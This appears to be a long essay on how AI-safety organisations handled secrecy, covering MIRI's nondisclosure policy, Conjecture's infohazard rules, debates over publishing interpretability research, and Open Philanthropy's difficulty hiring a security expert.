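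The third reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two examples to explain when this would happen. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 lies between 1.97 and 2.03. The user can see how large the error could be, but calculations don't get any faster, so if MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the programs that can. An insight of that kind might lead to more capable AI five or ten years later.

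MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, so Soares favoured long delays. He conceded that the worry mattered less if AGI was very near, because a new theory would not have time to affect how people built it. But his colleagues disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Researchers who shared this worry had begun to hold back from ideas whose consequences they had not checked. MIRI tried "closed" retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long procedure and the support of everyone present. Researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider discussions. These reports agree with the study of the Federal Reserve's transcripts, but they come from people who had chosen to work at MIRI, and wider discussion does not necessarily produce better results. Soares said he was describing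 his thinking and did not expect the post to persuade every rational reader.

He listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose insights that could have speeded up their work.
- Visitors and outside scientists could give less feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and practical overhead.

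MIRI planned to offset some of the harm its nondisclosure policy would do to recruitment, and Soares was not very worried that the policy would slow other researchers. He expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks in full, and they were the reason it had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 MIRI had more money, and many other people were promoting AI safety, so it depended less on public attention.

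### A publication policy with no thief in it

Soares did not mention theft or spying in any of his reasons. If a MIRI researcher left an unencrypted laptop on a train, MIRI would still have saved the time papers would have taken, and outsiders would still have no need of its half-formed ideas. Researchers could still talk freely in closed rooms, at least until they learned of the loss. Only the worry about capabilities would be affected, because whoever found the laptop could use an insight just as well as someone who read it in a journal.

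That worry would have justified locks and screening if MIRI had followed it to its conclusion. MIRI's stated remedy, delaying publication, keeps ideas from people who wait for papers but not from people who steal drafts. Announcing that it has secrets also makes an organisation more likely to attract thieves, though in 2018 MIRI was saying publicly that its work had no obvious practical use.

Part of the policy ran against need-to-know. Researchers had previously worried about the risks of an idea before telling one another, and Soares wanted them to put off that question until someone proposed sharing the idea outside MIRI. Ideas should therefore have moved more freely inside MIRI than before. The policy did allow for choosing recipients, and he mentioned other closed research groups and groups committed to the "security mindset" as possibilities. But it had no named adversary and no account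 of how to stop one, so it makes much more sense as a decision about how a small research group should spend its time and when it should publish than as a security plan.

### Reactions, and a dispute about secrets between colleagues

Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark of OpenAI thought it useful for one organisation to try this, if only because others could then observe the consequences. On the community's forums, a student planning a dissertation on related problems feared spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were preparing by reading its published work. A third said biosecurity had a similar problem, where discussing a defence can give an attacker ideas.

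The best-known criticism from a former employee is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, who wrote that she had mostly kept quiet about her time there because she was afraid. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, taught reasoning techniques to the same community.) She reported that researchers were told not even to ask one another about their work, since the answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

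This resembles the need-to-know sharing at RAND's ISL2. It also predates the November 2018 announcement, because Taylor had left by then. MIRI therefore seems to have tried compartmentalizing information internally before it told the public about nondisclosure, although Soares later argued that colleagues should be able to share ideas freely.

One reader responding to the criticism thought secrecy towards the public sensible but secrecy between colleagues "nuts", since people at MIRI presumably understood the dangers. Another thought all the rules described could be reasonable if some of the information really had to stay secret. Someone answered that the rule hid only who was working on a secret project, which was far too little for anyone to reconstruct an AI technique. Someone else suggested that researchers might have liked a blanket rule because it spared them from judging what they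 could say, but was told that the rule was compulsory. A commenter who had looked into Leverage, another organisation in the same social circle, thought its secrecy had been far worse than MIRI's.

A security officer might have defended the rule more easily than the researchers did, because even the existence of a project can be sensitive. The CIA assumed this when it gave its compartments codewords. But the officer would also have explained to newcomers what the rule protected, and Taylor evidently left without an explanation that satisfied her.

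The discussion soon moved to other matters. Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, answers a comment by the blogger Scott Alexander, who disputed her account of what had caused her mental health problems. Her first post had a score above 200 before his comment. By the time she wrote the second, that score had fallen to 61, and his comment stood at 382. The votes reflect the whole dispute, so they don't measure readers' opinion of the secrecy alone.

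### The research fails and MIRI returns to public argument

Two years after the announcement, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research begun in 2017 and said MIRI's leaders were looking for more promising paths. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirmed that MIRI was scaling the work back. Soares's summary, which MIRI repeated on LessWrong, was that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main work.

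Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy was to blame, because they have not seen most of the work. Outside criticism might have exposed a bad idea earlier, and Soares listed losing it among the policy's drawbacks, but research on new foundations for a science often fails in public too. The policy also covered only part of MIRI's output, and in 2020 MIRI still published papers and posts on other subjects, including an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Its fear about donors did not come true in those two years, at least not badly. MIRI described its funding as good and did not run a fundraiser that winter.

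By 2022 MIRI was deliberately sharing more of its thinking. When Bensinger explained the release of "Six Dimensions", he said that MIRI had become less confident about which plan was best, and now thought a good outcome was more likely if the wider community had more candid conversations. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches to alignment, so that others could join whichever worked best. MIRI also shared more because Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped concentrating on their own alignment research and had more time to write.

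MIRI then made policy and public communication its priority, aiming for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. It looked back on the failed research in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader replied that they had hoped for the shift to policy and communication for some time, but wondered whether staff hired for technical ability could adapt to it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in 2026 MIRI still mainly argues in public. Its renewed openness covers its views on AI and the dangers ahead, while publishing the results of the closed programme would be a separate decision.

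### Could the community keep a secret, and did it ask anyone how?

MIRI's record is evidence that rationalists could keep secrets. "Six Dimensions" stayed private for more than four years, and no large leak from the 2017 research is publicly known. The basilisk is usually cited as evidence that they could not, and the forum could not in fact take back a post, partly because at least one member kept copies out of principle. But readers of Roko's post were also moderately good at keeping quiet in 2010, when they refused to share it with curious strangers.

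MIRI's experience is decent evidence that researchers from an open community can agree to keep quiet, but almost no evidence about whether they can protect a valuable secret from a capable thief. A foreign agency that copied MIRI's files would have had strong reasons to hide it. More probably, no such agency tried, since MIRI described its work as of no practical interest to most people outside.

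The public record better fits the other possibility, that the community chose secrecy but sought no security expertise to carry it out. Soares weighed the costs of secrecy at length but never discussed who might steal the results. Yudkowsky knew what screening and isolated servers were for but still wanted security researchers mainly to work on alignment. When Conjecture published its own rules, it noted that very few forum posts had tried to turn talk about information hazards into a policy people could follow.

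Public documents may be misleading here, since an organisation that takes security seriously has reason not to describe its precautions. MIRI could have hired a consultant and said nothing. Lack of money is a weaker explanation than in the early years, because MIRI had expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, enough to pay for at least one good security engineer. More plausibly, MIRI thought it had little worth stealing yet. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might matter to AI capabilities if the programme succeeded, which it did not.

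MIRI had largely stopped being open, which weakens the claim that openness kept intelligence officers away. If the claim were right, an organisation with closed rooms and rules about what colleagues could ask should have suited them better than an ordinary laboratory, but no such recruits are publicly known. The claim is easier to defend if it means that the two groups overlooked each other. A former intelligence officer in 2018 was unlikely to be reading LessWrong, and Soares used the post announcing the secrecy to advertise for mathematicians and software engineers.

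## Conjecture's need-to-know policy and the dispute over publishing interpretability research

On 29 July 2022 the alignment company Conjecture (2022) published the rules its staff had to follow when they came across a dangerous idea. The rules covered employees' day-to-day conduct, including what to tell a romantic partner, whereas MIRI's 2018 announcement had mostly explained why its results would stay private by default.

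The company was about four months old. It had started with three founders and five other employees, according to *Conjecture*, a review of its first eight months (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). Part of its work was studying how large language models work internally. It expected staff to stumble on ways to make AI more capable in the process, and it wanted to keep these from companies that would use them.

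Conjecture notes that people use "infohazard" both for information that harms whoever hears it and for information that could lead to collective destruction if it spreads. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had asked LessWrong to stop using the word in the second sense. Conjecture still used it that way, but limited its policy to information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, so the policy doesn't cover facts that would only embarrass the company.

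### Three levels and a list of names

Every project gets one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, always including the coordinator | All project members and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | All project members agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
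| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and nobody can take the information back |

Suppose an engineer studying how a model stores facts notices a change that would speed up training. She takes it to Connor Leahy, the chief executive and infohazard coordinator. Anyone can ask him to open a secret project, and he must justify a refusal. If he agrees, they write an access document listing everyone who knows and move any existing notes to a folder that only those people can open. To bring in a colleague, she asks the project's leader and then tells the other members, who can object. Leahy settles any objection and can veto someone everyone else supports. Everything related to the project stays secret unless the members agree in writing to share a particular fact more widely.

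Conjecture's policy is to immediately fire anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a founder. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about the decision with the people who know the secret. If he is the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour decides. Conjecture promises to be lenient about mistakes because it wants to hear about them quickly.

The policy lists five "presumptive infohazards", which staff should treat as dangerous from the start:

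1. Code that trains networks faster.
2. A new technique that does so.
3. A new theory that leads to such techniques.
4. The fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training.
5. The fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

A laboratory may have reason to hide its interest in a published method. Researchers publish far more training tricks than anyone has time to test, and a rival who learns which one a serious laboratory picked can skip most of the testing. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. A drawback of the rule is that an engineer can't ask a friend at another company whether a published method worked for them.

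### Why thirty people are too many

Conjecture keeps secrets even from its own staff because "trust does not scale". If each of *n* people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Conjecture gives the results for 30 people, and those for five come from the same formula.

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | All 5 people do | All 30 people do |
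|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concludes that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. That doesn't follow if each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, because the chance that all 30 keep it is then about 74 per cent. The three probabilities are illustrations, and Conjecture offers no evidence about which is closest to the truth. The formula also leaves out time, although Conjecture notes elsewhere in the policy that a secret is harder to keep for ten years than for a month. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet for one year, the chance that all 30 do so for two years is about 5 per cent.

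Independence is a strong assumption in a small office. Colleagues share the same training, misread the same unclear rule and go to the same parties, so if one keeps quiet, the others are more likely to as well. For a given average *p*, this makes the chance that everyone keeps quiet higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where all 30 either keep quiet or talk together, a *p* of 95 per cent means a 95 per cent chance that everyone keeps quiet. But *p* may fall as a group grows, if people feel less responsible for a secret that many others know.

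Dividing people into groups of five limits the damage from a leak but does not prevent leaks. If 30 people work in six separate groups of five, and each person has a 95 per cent chance of not leaking, the chance that nobody leaks is still 21 per cent. But each person can give away only one group's secret, so on average between four and five of the six secrets stay safe. Conjecture's arrangement is weaker because the coordinator belongs to every group. An attacker who recruited him or got into his accounts could learn all the secrets.

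### Security habits without a spy

Much of the policy would be familiar to someone who had held a security clearance. The default is "need to know", staff sign nondisclosure agreements, and the access lists resemble the formal compartments at RAND's ISL3, though without the background checks and software alerts. Conjecture tells staff to share secrets in conversation rather than in writing where possible, and warns that Google documents keep deleted text in their editing history. If someone at a coffee gathering describes an exciting idea close to a staff member's secret project, the staff member may listen but not share the secret in return, even if the two might never meet again. Conjecture also argues that staff shouldn't decide whether to tell their romantic partners secrets based on whether they trust them, because colleagues would then have to trust everyone's partners.

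Conjecture also tried to avoid some of the problems the CIA had found in its compartments. At Conjecture, access to a secret is not supposed to confer status, and a junior engineer may know things that a senior one does not. The company recognised that secrecy would be hard on a young, mostly immigrant staff whose friends were largely their colleagues. It considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects, and adding to some groups a trusted person who would know the secret in outline and offer emotional support, but it did not guarantee either. It also said that it should by default avoid employing people who find secrets difficult.

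The policy aims to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, "rather than being spy-resistant". Conjecture left information security and operational security to later policies, and withheld the details of the precautions it already had. Between organisations, it relied on the threat of a ruined reputation to deter leaks, which it thought sufficient while alignment was a small field. That threat may well deter a researcher who wants to stay in the field and expects to be caught, but it would not deter a spy, and someone who leaks by talking carelessly may never learn that they were the source.

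The eight outsiders whom Conjecture thanks by name, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, are known for their writing on AI, not for security work. One commenter, who used the vocabulary of classified programmes, suggested that the company approve statements about its work in advance and let staff rehearse them. An employee who can only answer "I can't talk about that" has to judge on the spot what else is safe to say.

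By November 2022, however, Leahy and colleagues were advertising for a security lead, one of at least nine vacancies. By then Conjecture had built its own system for running large models and raised money from investors. The timing fits the idea that organisations look for security staff once they have something to protect. The vacancy also suggests that, at least by 2022, people in this community had not simply overlooked the security profession.

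### Objections, and how the policy fared

The most detailed objections came from a commenter at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. He objected to requiring every member of a project to agree before a secret could be reclassified as private, arguing that an organisation that has to move fast can't work by consensus. Another reader pointed out that the rule gets stricter as more people learn a secret, even though widely known secrets are the least worth guarding.

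The Lightcone commenter expected that outside review would make decisions take months instead of days, and proposed that the reviewers promise an answer within a month. He wanted the coordinator to answer questions about sharing the same day and requests for a new collaborator within two days. Otherwise, he thought, teams would finish months late because they were waiting for permission to talk to one another. He also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that a second person know everything. By Conjecture's arithmetic, adding a person with a 95 per cent chance of keeping each secret would reduce every secret's chance of staying secret by a twentieth, which may be acceptable if it gives Leahy a second opinion.

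Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version on the company's website, keeps the consensus rule and the outside reviewers. It gives job titles instead of the names of Leahy's deputies. It also omits a list of possible reviewers and a promise to write better guidance on assigning levels after a few months' trial.

Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that researchers at different organisations could talk and know what each could repeat. Four months later, Leahy and colleagues reported that many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, though they knew of one that had done so privately. In the same review, they decided to publish ordinary research faster and with less polish because they wanted criticism.

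In 2023 outside critics complained that the policy made Conjecture's new research plan hard to evaluate. They also feared that staff who saw only their own projects could not judge whether the company as a whole was making AI more dangerous. Conjecture had given accountability as its first reason for publishing the rules. Outsiders can hold the company to those rules, but they cannot see whether it labels the right projects secret or whether a leak has gone unnoticed.

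### Arguing in public about what not to say

One LessWrong member looking for guidance found that Conjecture had described a process for handling infohazards but no criterion for identifying them. Employees have little beyond the five examples to help them recognise one. Someone else on the forum suspected that the community had no established standard because protecting infohazards means censorship, which conflicts with its commitment to seeking the truth. In practice, a member who thinks an idea is harmless can't show this in public without describing the idea, so a mistaken label may stay in place for years.

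A December 2023 proposal tried to make secrecy workable among researchers who disagree about which ideas are dangerous. If one researcher tells another something they consider dangerous, the listener keeps it secret, even if they think the worry absurd, unless they already knew it or later discover it independently. Otherwise each researcher would release whatever was safe according to their own theory, and even if one of them had the right theory, others would release the part that was dangerous. A commenter suggested that the rule would ideally have a time limit, so that someone who would have found the idea a week later would have to keep it secret for only a week, but was unsure whether this could work in practice. Nobody can measure how long the discovery would have taken, and hearing an idea may lead a person towards rediscovering it.

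Other forum writers think secrecy rests on a false picture of science, in which a lone genius solves the problem and everyone else matters little. Their example is Einstein, who was a patent clerk when he published his first great papers and could not have written them if physics research had circulated only among professors at a few universities. Their opponents answer with Claude Shannon, who seems to have worked out most of information theory before anyone else saw the problem. If alignment is more like information theory, a small group loses less by keeping its work secret, but nobody can tell in advance which kind of field it is.

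*My Mental Model of Infohazards* (MadHatter, 2023) takes the most radical position. This pseudonymous LessWrong post credits Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, as its main influence. MadHatter starts from the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and concludes that the only stable numbers of people who know a secret are zero, one and everyone. MadHatter also holds that nothing is very dangerous once everybody understands how it works, so a secret shared by a few people protects no one and only gives them power over the rest. MadHatter therefore advises anyone who suspects that one other person knows a dangerous fact to tell a government first, and then the public.

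The claim about numbers is too strong if a secret only has to last for a while. If two people each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, it stays secret about 98 times in 100, and MadHatter admits that "permanently stable" and "stable for a long time" may differ in ways that matter to others. In AI, a year's delay could be most of the purpose of secrecy. The claim that universal knowledge brings safety is harder to believe, because knowledge provides no defence against some dangers.

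A reader of *My Mental Model of Infohazards* offered what they considered a better argument for a similar conclusion. They argued that some information leads to catastrophe whatever anyone does, while other dangers can be reduced, and that one person is not clever enough to tell which is which. They therefore favoured a responsible disclosure process over telling nobody or everybody, though they doubted that the authorities share one's values. Disclosure helps only if the authorities can act in time. A health agency that learned of a new way to cause a pandemic would have to work out how to prevent pandemics in general, which governments have been trying to do for decades.

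### Should interpretability researchers publish?

In 2023 these disagreements centred on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers hope eventually to use it to detect a model that is deceiving its users, but understanding a model better may also show them how to improve it.

The immediate cause was a paper on H3, a new design for language models. People in AI safety worried on Twitter that interpretability research had helped to produce it, as Lawrence Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. He did not think that H3 should change anyone's mind much, but it started the conversation that led Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) to write *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*

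They thought the case for publishing was strong. Publishing has the usual benefits of credit and criticism. Alignment also probably needs many people who build on each other's work, and newcomers can't read documents that circulate only among friends.

But Hobbhahn and Chan also described three ways in which an interpretability finding could make AI more capable. First, it could directly contain an improvement, though they knew of no example. Second, it could inspire one. Two recent papers had cited Anthropic's study of "induction heads" as a core motivation. An induction head is a part of a model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Third, better interpretability tools could let engineers see sooner whether a change had worked. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the danger would grow in proportion to interpretability's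 usefulness, so the research might have seemed harmless only because it was not yet good enough to help anyone.

They also thought that a few findings would matter far more than the rest, so safely publishing five minor results would teach a researcher little about whether a major one would be safe to publish. A major result might, for example, explain superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. An explanation could make models much easier to interpret and might also make them ten times cheaper to run.

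Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to match the audience to the risk. From smallest to largest, the audiences are trusted colleagues who receive a private draft, readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, arXiv readers, and a conference audience. They advised the most caution for fundamental insights and very little for one more example of a known mechanism. They told beginners not to worry, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do much harm. The private drafts would typically be Google documents, whose editing history Conjecture had warned its staff about. Like Conjecture, Hobbhahn and Chan considered whom to tell but not who might steal the draft.

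Nate Soares of MIRI, when asked for his opinion, said he would have preferred a large interpretability community that shared research freely among its members, kept it from everyone else, and promised not to use it to build more capable AI. He had praised interpretability in public and did not want the praise to hide the danger. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and that closing it would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would discover serious capability improvements first, and he thought it would have to go private before it found them. He thought closing research aimed directly at capability was much more urgent.

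Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that people should worry more about which research to do than about whether to publish it. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics excited by more capable AI, and accepted that "do no harm" was too high a standard. Stephen Casper, another researcher, added that many methods for making a network easier to understand also make it perform worse, so engineers would have little reason to copy them.

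Commenters disagreed about how the field makes progress. James Payor thought Anthropic's work on the circuits inside transformers was excellent but that publishing it had probably done harm, because people find it easier to improve a model than to understand one. He favoured invitation-only workshops. A commenter on the other side quoted the forum writer 1a3orn, who compared interpretability to cars and software libraries, which became good through thousands of small changes by people who used them. A closed group might find one great insight if that is what the field is waiting for, but secrecy would be very harmful if the field needs a reliable tool that every engineer uses. 1a3orn would accept AI arriving six months earlier in exchange for engineers who could routinely look inside their models.

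Another argument for openness was that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so a publication would speed up interpretability proportionally much more. This seems right for most papers, but the argument is weaker for a rare discovery that helps both fields, since more people in capabilities are ready to exploit it.

Only one invited contributor, a researcher who gave his name as Lucius, mentioned vetting. He wanted proper nondisclosure agreements and background checks between organisations, or at least agreements kept as a matter of honour, in place before anyone made a discovery that needed them. He feared that the field would otherwise lose time setting them up when it had the least time to spare.

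### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Interpretability researchers have mostly chosen to publish openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) publicly sets out the field's unsolved questions. Its writers, who included Nanda and Casper, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (which Hobbhahn runs) and several universities. Lee Sharkey had earlier worked at Conjecture under its secrecy policy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for interpretability in a public essay, partly because it could help scientists understand patterns that AI finds in data such as protein sequences. Anthropic has also described a formal infohazard review for difficult cases, so it may not publish everything.

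Some researchers now treat better models as a goal of interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits the close study of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words, with many fundamental improvements, and urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to improvement. Much of that study was informal and did not come from the mechanistic school, so it only partly confirms Soares's forecast. Still, he thought this kind of progress should make the field consider restricting publication, and the field as a whole still publishes openly.

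A more common complaint in 2026 is that outsiders check the work too little. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want researchers to review one another's experiments continuously and develop shared guidelines, because hospitals and makers of autonomous systems can't rely on findings that nobody can certify. A small circle of trusted readers could do some of that reviewing, but would have trouble persuading a hospital to rely on experiments it had never seen.

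## Open Philanthropy's search for a security expert

Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert in February 2018, four years before Conjecture advertised for a security lead in 2022, and had not found one by June 2019. The wealthy foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), disasters that could harm people all over the world. Two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), described the search in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* and explained why they thought it had failed. They were giving their own views, not the foundation's official position.

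The expert would have judged which security measures were feasible and how well each might deter an attacker. The expert would also have helped Open Philanthropy's grantees adopt those measures and encouraged more security specialists to work on catastrophic risks. Zabel and Muehlhauser, like Yudkowsky, feared that states would steal AI technology and that a thief would use it carelessly. They added that fear of theft might lead even a project far ahead of its competitors to cut its safety tests short. Their other worry was biology, where a study of gaps in a country's defences against disease can also help an attacker. They wrote that this problem already made it harder for the foundation and its grantees to study important parts of the subject.

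In 2018, at least one major funder, Open Philanthropy, was looking for help from the security profession. The foundation also thought it had something to protect, at least in biology. Its search does not explain why so few security experts had joined alignment research in earlier years, when nobody is known to have looked for them in this way.

### Why the post stayed empty

Senior security professionals, including candidates for the job, repeatedly told Zabel and Muehlhauser that a talented expert could choose among many employers, run a large team on an interesting problem and earn a six- or seven-figure salary. Nonprofits may have been unable to match that pay, but Open Philanthropy had far more money than most nonprofits. Its staff do not report what salary they offered, so it is impossible to tell whether the foundation could not match other employers' pay or chose not to.

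The work would also have brought less prestige within the profession than a job at a large technology company, and would have helped less in getting the next job. These drawbacks are another market reason, though a higher salary would only partly make up for them.

The post also had no recognised title. It was neither a security analyst's job nor that of a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, and Zabel and Muehlhauser thought this put off cautious candidates. The usual explanations don't cover this very well. The lack of a title may partly reflect how little the foundation knew about security, since an employer with friends in the profession might have known how to turn the work into one or two ordinary jobs.

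Zabel and Muehlhauser admitted that they lacked this knowledge, which made it harder to attract and judge candidates. They hoped that people who already cared about catastrophic risks would enter the profession and later advise them on whom to hire. Of all their reasons, their lack of knowledge is closest to the version of the cultural claim in which the two groups overlook each other.

Their other reasons reflected the foundation's own choices. The expert would learn sensitive information and the weak points of several organisations, so they were particularly careful about whom they hired. An American intelligence agency can order a background investigation, but a foundation depends much more on people it trusts to vouch for a candidate, and this one knew few people in the field. Ordinary companies face the same danger. In *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a manager who has interviewed more than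 a hundred security engineers recalls that people who ran botnets, networks of hijacked computers, tried to join the company. Zabel and Muehlhauser also feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with the foundation's expert despite misgivings, because the foundation paid them. In both cases the foundation's caution helped to keep a security expert out, and that caution was partly meant to protect secrets. Based on the cultural claim, we would have expected the foundation's openness to cause the trouble.

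Zabel and Muehlhauser do not list openness among the reasons, nor do they report that any candidate objected to public research or that any grantee objected to secrecy. They wanted discreet people who would be comfortable doing confidential work for long periods, requirements that would be familiar to a former intelligence officer. They suggested that recruits might train at a large technology company or perhaps at the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ.

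Security experts and people working on catastrophic risks also differed in their goals and ways of reasoning, which could have kept them apart even if both had been equally secretive. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that security experts who already cared about catastrophic risks would find the work more attractive and do it better. Such people might concentrate more on attacks by states, and would be used to the numerical forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates that their colleagues relied on. An intelligence officer would probably already take attacks by states seriously, but might well find the forecasts strange.

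The post is an employer's account of its own failed search, so it is strong evidence that the foundation wanted an expert and had trouble finding one, but much weaker evidence about what the experts were thinking. Zabel and Muehlhauser do not say how many people they considered, how many offers they made or who turned them down. Candidates who withdrew may have mentioned pay because it was a polite reason to give. Anyone who found the community too odd to consider probably never applied, and so gave no reason. The post was also meant to interest readers in security careers, and saying that experts are scarce and well paid helps to do that.

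### Consultants who missed the point

A reader who had hired security consultants a couple of times commented that it had been no harder than other hiring. The reader thought a company paying $200 an hour or more could probably find someone to explain how to encrypt its servers, but guessed that Open Philanthropy needed someone rarer, who could invent new cryptographic methods or turn theories of international relations into security procedures.

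The foundation replied that it mainly wanted something closer to a security officer, who would think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including a targeted attack by a state, and design partly custom protections. The officer would also ask users how much inconvenience they could accept, and then train them. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, who had not met its needs. In another reply, it added that it had found it difficult to find experienced security experts who could readily adapt their usual thinking to the foundation's threats.

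When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, published Jarrah Bloomfield's review of information security as a career, someone raised the same puzzle, asking why an organisation couldn't just explain to a contractor what it was worried about. A commenter answered with two cases. A company with altruistic goals had hired contractors because it feared that an attack could stop it from achieving its mission. The company explained this clearly, but the contractors wrote the kind of security policy that reassures customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The commenter did not blame the contractors much, since many companies pretend to care about a mission more than money.

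In the second case, the commenter asked the CISO of a large technology company how an AI start-up should protect technology that could do great damage if it leaked. One suggestion was insurance against cyberattacks. The commenter objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The CISO first responded that nobody could sue the laboratory for that, but then agreed. The commenter thought the CISO was unused to considering risks beyond the company's survival, rather than callous.

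These stories suggest a mismatch in goals that has little to do with publishing. A commercial security team protects its employer from losses, and it may reasonably decide that a determined foreign government is not worth resisting. People who worry about catastrophic risks want to protect everyone else too, which can justify precautions that would make no commercial sense. The CISO's quick agreement suggests that some experts could learn this in one conversation, but the contractors missed the point even after hearing an explanation.

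Bad consultants may be part of the problem too. A junior consultant at a large firm, who had entered the field after hearing it recommended as a way to do good, wrote on a community forum that most of the firm's projects were useless for the client's security. In one kind of project, the consultant would ask whether the client had installed a certain product and, if not, report that its systems were highly insecure. The account covers one person's five projects in a year, but several people who had worked in security or bought security advice replied that their experience had been similar. An organisation without its own expert would struggle to tell such advice from good advice.

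### Training insiders instead

Since outside experts were hard to attract, Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people already worried about catastrophic risks should consider learning security. They expected many of these people to come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good and shares many members with the rationalist community. Anyone who trained and then failed to find a suitable job would still have a well-paid profession. One reader who worked at Google applied for a six-month placement there as a security engineer because of the post.

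Another reader, who had once tried to hire a security officer, was less sure that training newcomers would work. The reader suspected that it was harder to become good at security by choosing it as a career than to become good at machine learning that way. It might be worth trying to get established security experts interested in catastrophic risks instead. But many of the security people the reader knew thought the community's worries were wrong, though some had a similar worry, that mass surveillance could lead to a permanent totalitarian state.

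Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim continued the argument in May 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish had run security for a cryptocurrency company and worked on Anthropic's security team, and Heim studied AI governance. They stressed how many targets an attacker could choose from. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, contains more than 20 million lines of code. They urged AI organisations to start with simple measures, such as up-to-date software and strong login checks, because security is hard to add later. They also considered training and background checks essential.

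One reader asked what secrets would be worth keeping when most AI research was public and outsiders soon rebuilt much of what companies withheld. A LessWrong commenter agreed that preventing such attacks was extremely hard but thought it mattered little, since very little of the research that makes AI more capable spreads between researchers through espionage. The objection was reasonable in 2022, and it is a rare record of someone in the community considering information security and deciding that it was not very important. But it was based on what researchers already published, and a company that stopped publishing would give spies more reason to target it.

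In April 2023, four years after Open Philanthropy's post, 80,000 Hours made information security one of its top recommended careers. People at important organisations, particularly AI laboratories, had often told it that security jobs were very important but difficult to fill. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* also reports that many of these employers wanted people who cared about doing good and preventing catastrophes.

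### How many experts the field needed

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that there was demand for about 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise in work on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it was at least plausible that demand would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated. Some people had advised against the career, mainly because they doubted there would be many such jobs.

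The field passed the lower forecast early. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that two years before, he and a colleague had been Anthropic's entire security team, both part-time. He estimated that the company now had a few dozen security staff. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver, who works for Coefficient Giving, has since estimated that about 120 people have done significant work, with existential risk in mind, on five problems, including the theft of models, the misuse of models, and AI systems that run without their developer's permission. Chaver estimates that this is equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time, which would mean that the average contributor spends between a third and a half of their time on it.

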